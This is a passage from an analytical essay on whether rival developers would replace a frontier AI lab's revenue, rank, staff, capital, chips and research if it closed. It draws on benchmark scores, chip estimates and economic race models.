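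OpenAI, by contrast, lost $10.9 billion from operations on $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, according to an unnamed source cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Its costs were therefore about $21 billion, and revenue covered less than half of them. A company in that position can increase its research without winning new customers, as long as investors keep funding it. Anthropic could also do this for a while. Mowshowitz notes that it had about $131 billion left of the $141 billion it had raised.

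Revenue probably still matters, because investors look at it. When OpenAI was seeking money before Anthropic's share sale, it told investors that its growth had accelerated, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. A rival that inherited a closed lab's customers would have an even stronger case to make to investors. The linking premise is therefore more plausible as the claim that revenue, or the prospect of it, helps a developer raise money for research. This effect is harder to measure, because the amount raised also depends on how investors feel about AI in general.

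Rivals also couldn't put all the extra revenue into research. If they gained $14 billion and spent half of it on serving the new customers, they would have $7 billion left. In the short run, new customers could slow research down. CNN Chile reports that Anthropic manages its computing capacity as a single pool and assigns it wherever it is most productive. In the third quarter the company also spent $5 billion on short-term capacity, which costs considerably more than its long-term deals. A rival similarly short of chips might have to take some from its researchers to serve its new customers.

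Better models can also bring in more revenue. If Mowshowitz is right about the third quarter, OpenAI gained ground because its models had improved relative to Anthropic's, and the revenue followed. He also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals commercially unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. Developers with the best models would then tend to have the most revenue even if revenue did nothing to improve a model. Supporting the linking premise would require showing that a developer did more or better research after gaining revenue for a reason other than better models, such as a government order against its competitor.

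## Testing whether another lab would take the leading position

A lab's place at the frontier is a separate matter from its revenue, and "place" can mean three things:

- a rank, such as being one of the three best developers;
- membership of the group of developers within a stated distance of the best;
- the influence that a leading developer has over rivals, governments and the norms of the industry.

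If the leading lab drops out, another lab always takes first place, but the number of close competitors can fall and stay lower. The new leader may also gain the old leader's influence and use it for different ends.

### Counting close competitors

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, publishes a Capabilities Index that combines a model's results on many standard tests into one score. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. At that rate, a gap of 7 points represents about six months of progress.

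The table lists the best model from each of the eight highest-scoring developers on 1 September 2026, with gaps calculated from Epoch's scores.

| Developer | Best model | Score | Points behind the best | Months behind, at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
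| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

A three-month cut-off leaves two developers at the frontier, which fits Alberto's view that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate. A six-month cut-off leaves six, including two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Alibaba. Loosening the cut-off by another half a point adds DeepSeek and Meta, for a total of eight.

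If Anthropic is removed from the table and nothing else changes, the best model is GPT-5.5 Pro and the six-month cut-off drops from 155.5 to 154.7. DeepSeek and Meta then qualify, and the number of developers within six months of the best rises from six to seven. With the three-month cut-off, the number falls from two to one. A defender and a critic could therefore use the same data to reach opposite conclusions about whether anyone would take Anthropic's place.

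To avoid this, the investigator should set the cut-off at a fixed score. Six developers had a model that scored at least 155.5, and without Anthropic there would have been five. Another developer replaces Anthropic only if it reaches that score because Anthropic is gone. DeepSeek and Meta were about a week's progress short of it, so they would probably have reached it soon with or without Anthropic, and that would not count as replacement.

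The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5 and from 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro, so either could be the better model. An earlier edition of the index had GPT-5.5 Pro slightly ahead. Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together whenever new results come in, so a model's score can change even when its own results have not. Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune their models to do well on particular tests. The index is too imprecise to show whether there are six close competitors or eight. The gap between the top two and everyone else is more certain, since their intervals barely overlap with those of the developers below them.

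The count of close competitors can also fall even if no developer leaves. Epoch's September figures don't include GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that Mowshowitz found impressive. If a new OpenAI model scored 167.5, five points above Claude Fable 5, and no other developer released anything, the six-month cut-off would rise to 160.5 and only OpenAI and Anthropic would be above it. Anyone making a claim about close competitors needs to redo the count after each major release.

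Some of the models close behind the leaders are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. According to Epoch AI, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months, so anyone citing the gap should state how they convert points to time. If a leading lab closed, a company with enough chips could quickly offer an open-weight model only a few months behind. But the company might not be able to build the next model, which it would need to do to replace the lab as a developer.

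### How often the lead changes

People sometimes cite rapid turnover at the top as a sign that any leader would soon have a successor. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch's index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model led for about seven weeks.

Those figures are for models, not companies. By the release dates in Epoch's September data, 17 models have taken the lead since GPT-4, but the leading company has changed only nine times. In the other eight cases, a new OpenAI model overtook an earlier one. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have ever led, and OpenAI did so for 73% of the time between the end of February 2024 and 1 September 2026. Its longest continuous lead in that period lasted seven months, across four successive models. This record is good evidence that one of these three companies will overtake another,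 but it is no evidence that a fourth would join them if one left.

The same data give a crude estimate of how much Anthropic has raised the public frontier. Anthropic has taken the lead three times, and its best model has never scored more than 1.2 points above the best model from any other company. OpenAI passed the first two leading Anthropic models after six and twelve weeks. Nobody had passed the third, Claude Fable 5, by 1 September, twelve weeks after its release. If every other company had released the same models on the same dates without Anthropic, the public frontier would have been only slightly lower, and for less than a quarter of the time.

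A defender could use this to argue that Anthropic has barely advanced the frontier. But the calculation assumes that competition from Anthropic did not make OpenAI or Google DeepMind release anything sooner, and critics of the lab think it did. It also leaves out models companies have built but not released.

### Whether influence passes to the successor

If Anthropic and Amodei are right that success gives a company more influence over policy and its rivals' standards, then it matters which company leads, even when the number of close competitors stays the same.

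Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow the development of AI capabilities is a possible example. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), notes that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, soon voiced their support. This may show that rivals listen to a company in the lead, but they may already have agreed with Amodei. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter on the same subject in July. The episode also doesn't show whether another chief executive in Amodei's position would have called for a slowdown.

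An investigator could use changes in the lead to check whether rivals copied a company's safety practices, or governments consulted it, more often while it was first than while it was second or third. But most leads have been short and narrow, and a government official is unlikely to treat Anthropic differently because it has moved from 0.3 points behind OpenAI to 0.8 points ahead. Influence probably depends more on a company's reputation over several years, which a rival can't gain by moving up one place.

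### Whether a forced takeover would reduce the risk

In 2026, users of LessWrong debated whether humanity would be less likely to go extinct if OpenAI forcibly took over Anthropic, perhaps with help from the US government. The person who asked the question thought it would not, because they trusted OpenAI's leaders less than Anthropic's and expected the other developers to keep racing. They thought that a takeover of both companies by Alphabet, Google's parent, would make extinction less likely, because Alphabet had better security and less commercial need for rapid progress in AI, and because that takeover would do much more to reduce the race.

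One commenter objected that ending the race requires two large AI companies to drop out, but would require only one if Anthropic did not exist. The commenter argued that a world without Anthropic is therefore safer, because destroying one company is easier than destroying two. The original poster replied that destroying one company isn't easier if it is as large as the other two combined. In the poster's example, an outside force would find it easier to destroy a hundred companies with one employee each than one company with a hundred employees.

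The reply works in the case of a takeover, which would make OpenAI larger, but less well if nobody had founded Anthropic, or if it closed and its staff scattered. The objector had treated all three as the same change. Another commenter doubted that removing companies one at a time is easier, and compared them to two snowballs that roll downhill and slow each other when they collide. Stopping one would let the other grow faster and perhaps become unstoppable.

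Another argument for having fewer developers is that each would have more reason to invest in safety, because a company pays for its own safety work but gets the full benefit only if it wins the race. The commenter said that with two companies instead of three, each is at least 1.5 times as likely to win, and two companies can also reach an agreement more easily. The figure of 1.5 assumes that the three companies are evenly matched, so each remaining company's chance would rise from a third to a half. The argument is weaker when there are more close competitors. If six companies were evenly matched and one left, each remaining company's chance would rise from a sixth to a fifth, which is only 1.2 times as high.

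A takeover also affects that number differently from a closure. OpenAI would own Claude Fable 5, so the best score would stay at 162.5 and the number of developers within six months of it would fall from six to five.

Another user asked why nobody had proposed taking over xAI, since they thought xAI and the Chinese developers were the reason OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind raced so hard. Someone answered that xAI was no longer a frontier lab, because all 11 of Musk's co-founders had left, along with much of the technical talent, and it had not produced a frontier model for some time. They added that taking it over might even speed up the race by giving its enormous supply of chips to more competent people. The first user disagreed, trusting an estimate that xAI was three months behind over one of seven months.

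On Epoch's scores, with a cut-off of six months behind the best model, xAI was a frontier developer in February 2026, was not one at the end of April, and was one again by September. When xAI released Grok 4.20 on 17 February, it was 4.1 points behind the best model, or about three and a half months. By 23 April OpenAI had released two better models and xAI had not improved on Grok 4.20, so the gap was 9.6 points, or just over eight months. Grok 4.6 reduced the gap to less than five and a half months in August.

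### How position affects conduct

Both sides of the takeover debate made assumptions about how developers behave when they are ahead or behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied this behaviour by pairing people recruited online and asking each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20% chance of being the last.

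The player in front at the end won a prize, but also risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. This risk rose with how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers recruited 471 people, and their main analysis covers the 2,888 decisions that 338 of them made from the second round onwards.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found practically no difference (0.03 standard deviations). People in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. A separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict how they played.

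The finding in the title came from exploratory analysis after these predictions had failed, and is fragile. In one version of the analysis, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%, with a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers left out the player's first-round choice, the reduction was 21% and the p-value was 0.113. Both reductions apply only after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. If the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the first version implies that each step of lead increased the odds of choosing Unsafe again by about 19%.

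The game's rules may also explain some of the effect. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone far behind could choose Unsafe at little risk. An AI developer that falls behind has no such protection if its own system, or anyone else's, causes a catastrophe.

The opponent's previous choice was a better predictor. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the analysis, if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. The researchers caution that this association may not be causal. If developers do behave like this, a lab's departure would remove the example it set for other labs, whether careful or reckless. That fits both Amodei's race to the top and his critics' fear that one lab's racing makes others race.

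Fudenberg and Koh approach the question mathematically. They imagine two companies that care only about profit, each of which can develop its technology at any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, *g*, which is somewhere in between. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety, both companies run the risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good, and the risk never falls as the gap grows. Before any disaster, a company with capability *A* earns

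profit = exp(α*A* − β*B*),

where *B* is its rival's capability. The number α measures how much a company gains from its own progress, and β, which is smaller, measures how much it loses from its rival's.

The companies may simply race forever. In the alternative, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the company behind races until it catches up, while the leader may race for a time and then pause until either safety or its rival has caught up. Once both companies are level with each other and with safety, they advance together at the speed of safety. Which of these patterns can last depends on the risk from racing, expressed as an equivalent constant hazard rate (a chance of disaster per unit of time):

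- below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain pacing, because either would gain by racing;
- from there up to (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both stable, in the sense that neither company gains by changing its behaviour alone;
- above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The hazard rate is 0.9, between the two, so either pattern can last. Two companies that start level with safety would each value pacing at 0.40 and racing at 0.34, relative to their current profit, so both prefer pacing. But if its rival will race regardless, a leader gets 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing from the start, so it races.

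In either case, the follower catches up when the leader slows down, so judged by rank alone, the leader has lost its place. But under pacing, the follower then slows down too, and the frontier stays level with safety. So even if a rival would catch up with a lab that paused, it doesn't follow that the pause would achieve nothing.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose each company sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, six months after building it. With *g* at one half, a company could race undetected for those six months and gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work. In the middle range of risk, pacing can last only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators embedded in the companies could help by revealing progress before release.

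The model is more useful for showing what could happen than for predicting what will. It has two companies, while Epoch's figures show at least six within six months of the best. In the model, the risk depends on how far the best technology is ahead of safety, not on which company built it, so it can't address the LessWrong users' disagreement about whether OpenAI's leaders are less trustworthy than Anthropic's. The model also assumes that safety knowledge advances at the same speed whoever leads, which leaves out Anthropic's main reason for building frontier models, that working on them improves safety research.

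### What rivals did during the 2026 training pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training in August and September 2026, which looks like a chance to see how rivals react when a leader slows down. Other developers kept releasing models. Epoch AI lists new ones from Alibaba on 2 August, Meta on 5 August, xAI on 12 August, and Google DeepMind and DeepSeek on 13 August. None of these models came within five points of Claude Fable 5.

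These releases are weak evidence of how the developers reacted, because training and testing a large model usually takes months and they must have done most of the work beforehand. A rival that sped up in August would probably have released nothing as a result by 1 September, when Epoch's data end.

Later scores may not show whether another lab would take the lead either. At 14 points a year, the frontier advances by about half a point in two weeks, while a leading model's score is uncertain by about three points in either direction. A lab would have to stop all progress for about eleven weeks to fall three points behind, but OpenAI and Anthropic stopped only part of their training.

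The two companies also paused within the same two months. If one paused because the other had, that would be evidence that leading developers can restrain each other. If both were responding to the same worry about their models, the pauses would be little evidence of whether a rival follows a lab that slows down alone. The support that Altman, Hassabis and Musk gave to Amodei's proposal in September required no sacrifice from them and did not commit them to slowing down by any particular amount.

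Better evidence would come from each rival's records of how many chips it used for training in the weeks before, during and after the pauses. A rival that kept to its schedule would have narrowed the gap without replacing any of the work that OpenAI and Anthropic had put off. Only training that it added or brought forward because of the pauses would count as replacement. Even these records would cover only two cases, both temporary and partial. Rivals have little reason to change their plans if they expect a lab to resume soon, and would have much more reason if it closed.

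## Testing whether rivals would get the staff, capital and chips

Staff, capital and chips are inputs to a lab's work, unlike revenue and rank, which a lab gains from it. People on both sides of the argument describe these inputs as a pool that every developer draws on. If the pool is fixed, a lab uses only what its rivals would otherwise have used, and they get it back when the lab leaves. If the lab brought new people or money into the field, some of them may leave with it.

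Each input has its own replacement rate. Suppose a lab closes and, a year later, its rivals have more of each input than if it had stayed open. The increase equals 60% of the lab's researchers, 30% of the money it would have raised and 95% of its chips. The average, 62%, means very little because a developer needs all three inputs at once. Extra researchers achieve little at a company with no spare chips, and chips are no use to a company that can't afford to rent them. Adding the inputs together would also double-count some resources, because developers spend much of their capital on chips.

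For each input, an investigator has to find out whether the total amount could change within the period, whether the lab increased it, and who would otherwise get the lab's share.

### Staff

Over a few months, the number of people able to build a frontier model is almost fixed, because newcomers take time to train. Over several years, it can grow a lot. Epoch AI (2025) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both grown from small start-ups to thousands of full-time staff, but that growth doesn't show that either company enlarged the profession. Without Anthropic, some of its recruits would have worked at Google DeepMind and others would never have worked in AI. To tell the two groups apart, an investigator would need to know what other offers the recruits had when they accepted.

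Many researchers publish their employment histories, so it is easier to find out where they go when they leave a lab. But the fraction who join a rival is not the replacement rate. Suppose OpenAI has 100 vacancies and fills them with researchers from a lab that has just closed. If it would otherwise have hired 100 other people, and those people now give up on frontier AI, OpenAI is no larger than it would have been and the field has lost 100 researchers. The replacement rate is 0, even though everyone from the closed lab joined a rival.

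The rate is higher if rivals want more researchers than they can find. Meta behaved like such a rival in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) mentions that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hand-delivered soup to top researchers and offered them enormous pay packages. A company recruiting this hard would probably create jobs for the best people from a closed lab, but it might not for the rest.

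Some Anthropic staff might refuse to work for a rival. A critic of Anthropic on LessWrong claims that dozens of them work on capabilities there because they think it helps to have Anthropic at the frontier, and would not do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If this is right, Anthropic has enlarged the pool of people working on capabilities, which weakens the defense that it only took resources others would have used. But the claim is one outsider's account of other people's intentions. Fifty such people would be about 1% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, though a larger fraction of its capability researchers.

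They may have mattered far more in 2021, when most of the staff came from the AI safety community, so the replacement rate for staff could be much lower if nobody had founded Anthropic than if it closed now. People who have spent five years training large models might also find it harder to turn down a rival's offer than they expect. What former employees did after leaving is better evidence than what current employees say they would do.

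Counting staff can also miss the people who matter most. Another LessWrong user argues that breakthroughs at the labs often came from a handful of people whose approach was unpopular until it worked. The user's example is Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's early work on its GPT models. Without him, someone else might have had the idea a month later, but the user doubts it. If the user is right, rivals could replace 95% of a lab's researchers and still miss most of what the lab would have discovered. This is hard to use in an estimate because nobody can reliably identify such people before they succeed.

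A rival that hires people one at a time also doesn't get a working team. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a second model of competing developers, assumes that a company that stops development can never restart, since rebuilding its teams and infrastructure may cost too much. A rival that recruits from a closed lab would face part of the same cost, though it would avoid most of it by buying the whole lab.

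### Capital

One of Anthropic's defenders on LessWrong calls the company a middleman. On this view, if Anthropic had never existed, investors would still have paid for AI research and researchers would still have done it for the money, but at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other labs. A lab cannot stop this funding, but it can decide how much to take and spend some of that on alignment.

The argument works only if the replacement rate is close to 1, which is hardest to assume for capital. Investors can always buy something else, and they had no fixed budget for frontier AI. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier companies in its data had raised about $100 billion in total to date. By the end of 2026, Anthropic alone had raised $141 billion. If that growth came from enthusiasm for AI in general, rivals might have raised the money instead, but it could also have come from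 enthusiasm for Anthropic.

Whether a rival would get an investor's money probably depends on the investor. A cloud company such as Amazon wants a developer that will use its chips and attract customers, so it has reason to look for another if its first choice is unavailable. Someone who bought shares in Anthropic's public sale may have been happy with any fast-growing company. If that person had bought existing shares in Alphabet instead, the money would have gone to the seller, and Google would have had no more to spend on AI. A rival replaces a lab's capital only if it sells new shares, borrows more or receives more from its parent company.

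Records of rivals' fundraising would help test whether they would have received Anthropic's capital. If OpenAI turned investors away while Anthropic was also raising money, OpenAI wasn't limited by a lack of willing investors, and Anthropic's absence would have made little difference to how much it raised. The replacement rate is higher if OpenAI raised less than it wanted because investors preferred Anthropic.

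One lab's success may also bring money to its rivals by persuading investors that the business can be profitable, in which case the rivals would have raised less without it. A sudden closure could also reduce their funding, especially if the lab said it was closing because it could not make the technology safe. Its shareholders would lose most of their investment, and some would presumably hesitate to back another developer.

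Money for safety research may have a different replacement rate from money for capabilities. The defender who called Anthropic a middleman also argued that the company would do good even if it added to both. Without giving a source, the defender put the world's spending at $200 billion on capabilities and $0.1 billion on alignment, then imagined the first growing by 5% to $210 billion and the second growing tenfold to $1 billion. The defender's opponent replied that money does little to speed up alignment research, because each insight depends on earlier ones that nobody has had yet. That is a good reason not to treat ten times the money as ten times the progress. But if rivals would have supplied nearly all the extra money for capabilities and hardly any of the extra money for alignment, the defender's case is stronger than these figures suggest.

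### Chips

The evidence is best for chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much computing capacity five American developers had for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. It measures that capacity as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
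| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies own far more chips than their AI labs use. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that Google rents many of its chips to other firms or uses them for other purposes.

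OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, rent almost all their chips. Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon and Google, Epoch AI reports, so if Anthropic closed, those two companies would decide what happened to most of the chips it uses. Google could give its share to Google DeepMind, and Amazon could rent more to OpenAI, which is already a customer. Few companies make such decisions, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

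Over the next few months, the supply of chips is nearly fixed, because factories and data centres take a long time to build. Demand is high enough that a cloud company could quickly find new tenants. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mostly to OpenAI and Anthropic. If a lab closed, someone else would therefore very likely use its chips in the short run. This is less certain over a longer period, because suppliers base production on expected sales. Two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 had been added that year, and suppliers might build less without Anthropic's orders.

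Even in the short run, the "someone else" who gets Anthropic's chips need not be a frontier developer. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and that the five developers in the table probably used less than half. The rest ran smaller developers' models, social media recommendation systems and other software. If Anthropic's chips had gone to all other users in proportion to their existing chips, the four other developers in the table would have received between 33% and 46% of them. The replacement rate would be 1 if we count chips in use anywhere, but less than a half if we count only chips at those four companies.

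The true figure for the four is probably higher, since frontier developers have been willing to pay more than most. In 2026 xAI rented its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. Anthropic also rented part of Colossus 2, and agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the two. This is only one case, and xAI was not leaving the field, since it chose its tenant while planning a large expansion of its own. But it shows that chips can pass from one frontier developer to another while both stay in business.

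Not every chip suits every user. Amazon's own Trainium2 chips at a single site in Indiana provided around 500,000 of Anthropic's H100-equivalents, and a developer whose software runs on Nvidia's chips would need time to adapt it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports a warning in Anthropic's own filing that, if its needs change, the company could be left with leased infrastructure that does not suit them.

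The long-run rate may fall as the leading labs grow. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing capacity and quadruple theirs each year while the world's total triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Chipmakers could find other buyers for the chips of a lab that takes a tenth of their output, but they would struggle to replace a lab that takes 40% and would probably make fewer chips.

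### Dividing the same pool among more labs

The argument for founding a new lab is strongest if rivals would otherwise have used all its researchers, money and chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows how the new lab could increase the danger even in this case.

In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of being first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. Gan points out that the firms make this choice only once, so they can't respond to each other. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, the model assumes that firms see enormous value in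 being first and that AGI could cause a catastrophe if someone builds or releases it unsafely. The catastrophe would harm every firm, including any that had stayed out of the race.

The main result is that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves some of it from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

A simpler contest, which is not the one in the paper, shows why this can happen. Let the labs spend 100 units on speed between them, and let each lab's chance of being first equal its share of that spending. One lab then moves a single unit from safety to speed:

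- with two labs spending 50 each, its chance rises from 50% to 51 ÷ 101 = 50.5%, a gain of 0.5 percentage points;
- with four labs spending 25 each, its chance rises from 25% to 26 ÷ 101 = 25.7%, a gain of 0.7 points.

A lab gains more from the same sacrifice of safety when there are more labs. It may also lose less, because a lab with a one-in-four chance of winning is less likely to build the system that its safety work would have protected.

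Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn also find a critical number of firms, below which firms expect to gain from building AGI and above which they expect to lose. Above that number they still race, because a rival's catastrophe would harm them just as much and racing gives them a chance of winning. Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes a catastrophe less likely when AGI arrives if there are fewer firms than the critical number, and more likely if there are more.

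A critic can therefore accept that Anthropic brought in no new people, money or chips and still say that it made the race more dangerous. The five developers in Epoch AI's table had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in total, or an average of 1.2 million each. If the other four had shared the same total, they would have averaged 1.5 million each and, according to this model, would have used a larger part of it for safety. The argument requires a fixed pool. In a separate model, Gan assumes that each added lab brings its own computing capacity, which is the better assumption if Anthropic enlarged the supply of chips or money.

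The founding argument can still hold despite this result if the new lab is careful enough to make up for the extra speed. In the model, according to the Harris School of Public Policy, a firm that can convincingly commit to slower, safer development should lead its competitors to slow down as well, and a public project designed to put safety first could have a similar effect. Anthropic's stated willingness to delay or slow down depends on what its competitors do, so they have little reason to treat it as a firm commitment, though Anthropic's defenders might say that it plays this role.

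### Methods and demonstrations

OpenAI can't use a chip while Anthropic is using it, but both can use the same published method. Rivals can use what a lab has published while the lab is still operating, and they keep it after the lab leaves. For methods, an investigator should therefore ask how much later others would have found them, or believed in them enough to fund them.

People argue about the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reasoning that leads to good answers. A LessWrong user argues that everyone else would not have poured vast resources into the approach without this "flashy proof-of-concept". The user accepts that researchers everywhere were already thinking about the idea and trying small experiments, but doubts that they would soon have gone further on their own.

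Both points can be true. A small experiment is cheap, but a large training run is expensive and may fail. Managers who see a competitor's working model have reason to think the expense is likely to pay off. Since others were experimenting, somebody would probably have produced such a model eventually, but their experiments are weak evidence of when.

Rivals' internal records could narrow this down. A company that approved a large training run of this kind before o1 came out in September 2024 did not need OpenAI's example, while one that moved researchers and chips to the approach in the following weeks probably did. Release dates are less precise evidence, but a company that released a comparable model within two or three months of o1 had almost certainly started work on it before o1 came out.

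The same user guesses that if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stopped, powerful AI would arrive five to ten years later. The o1 example can't support such a precise estimate, and it supports only a much weaker claim about any one of them stopping. If OpenAI had been absent, Google DeepMind or Anthropic might have provided the demonstration a few months later. If all three had been absent, the companies that usually follow them would have had to take the risk themselves.

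Some companies may prefer to let rivals go first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models firms that can delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments without paying for them. If AI developers do this, losing a lab that experiments could slow its followers, even if they hired all its staff and rented all its chips.

Safety methods spread in the same way, which helps the labs' defenders. The LessWrong user who called Anthropic a middleman says the lab has been less willing than others to publish its capabilities research. If it publishes its safety work more freely, its published research helps rivals more with safety than with speed. But a company that sells its models can't hide what they do, and a successful product can persuade rivals to invest, as o1 did.

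Publishing capabilities research would not necessarily speed up the race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race in which every lab publishes all its capability findings at once. No lab can get ahead, so each has less reason to hurry, and they slow to the pace they would have chosen together. He notes that real releases fall short of this because they come late, labs keep some research private, and the findings also reach foreign rivals. Demonstrating a capability without publishing the method falls further short, because rivals learn what is possible but remain behind the lab that did it first.

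## Testing whether someone else would build the first dangerous system

Anyone who makes a claim about the first dangerous system has to define "catastrophe", since a model that can help shut down a city's power may arrive years before one that could kill everybody. The claim "someone else would build it first" also doesn't specify when.

### The chance of being first and the expected wait

A hazard rate can also describe how likely a lab is, per unit of time, to build the system if it has not already done so. Suppose three labs are working towards a dangerous system, knowingly or not, each with a constant hazard rate of 0.2 a year, and one lab's success or failure has no effect on another's. In any week, a lab that has not yet built the system has about a 0.4% chance (0.2 ÷ 52) of doing so, however long it has been trying.

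Write the three rates as *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃, and their sum as *H*.

1. In a very short time *dt*, lab 1 builds the system with probability *h*₁*dt* and fails to with probability 1 − *h*₁*dt*. Multiplying these chances of failure over many short periods gives exp(−*h*₁*t*), the chance that lab 1 still has not built it after *t* years.
2. The chance that no lab has built it is the product of three such terms, exp(−*Ht*). Together, the labs behave like a single lab with a rate of *H*.
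3. The expected wait is the area under that curve, which is 1 ÷ *H*.
4. In the next *dt*, some lab builds the system with probability *H dt*, and lab 1 does so with probability *h*₁*dt*. If the first system arrives at that moment, the chance that it is lab 1's is *h*₁ ÷ *H*. This fraction is the same at every moment, so it is also lab 1's overall chance of being first.

With three labs at 0.2 a year, *H* is 0.6. Each lab has a one-in-three chance of being first, and the expected wait is 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 years. If one lab leaves and the others carry on unchanged, *H* falls to 0.4. Each remaining lab then has a one-in-two chance of being first, and the expected wait is 2.5 years. The remaining labs have taken over all of the departed lab's chance of being first, but the system arrives ten months later on average.

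The delay depends on how likely the departing lab was to be first. If that chance was *p*, the lab's exit multiplies the wait by 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). Losing a lab with a one-in-ten chance extends the wait by 11%, and losing one with a two-in-three chance triples it. Anyone who says that a lab is far ahead and that its exit would change nothing therefore needs to explain why its rivals would speed up.

They might, of course, by hiring its staff or renting its chips. Hazard rates are absolute quantities, so they have a replacement rate like any other:

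- if the two rivals' rates stay at 0.2, the replacement rate is 0 and the wait is 2.5 years;
- if they rise to 0.25, the replacement rate is 50% and the wait is 2 years;
- if they rise to 0.3, the replacement rate is 100% and the wait is 1.67 years, as before.

The rivals' rates could also fall if they had been hurrying mainly to beat the lab that left. If each rate fell to 0.15, the wait would be 3.3 years.

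A later date for the first dangerous system is useful if people spend the extra time making the system safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race in which every party places enormous value on being first would probably leave less time for alignment work and divert resources from it. The race would also make cooperation on safety research harder, presumably between the United States and China. If that is right, a slower race might allow both more time for alignment work and better use of that time.

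### How much effort rivals would add

The same arithmetic appears in the economics of patent races. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, models identical firms competing for a prize that goes to the first to make a discovery. Each firm makes a single payment at the start, which sets its hazard rate for the whole race. Larger payments raise the rate, eventually with diminishing returns, and each firm chooses its payment based on what it expects the others to spend.

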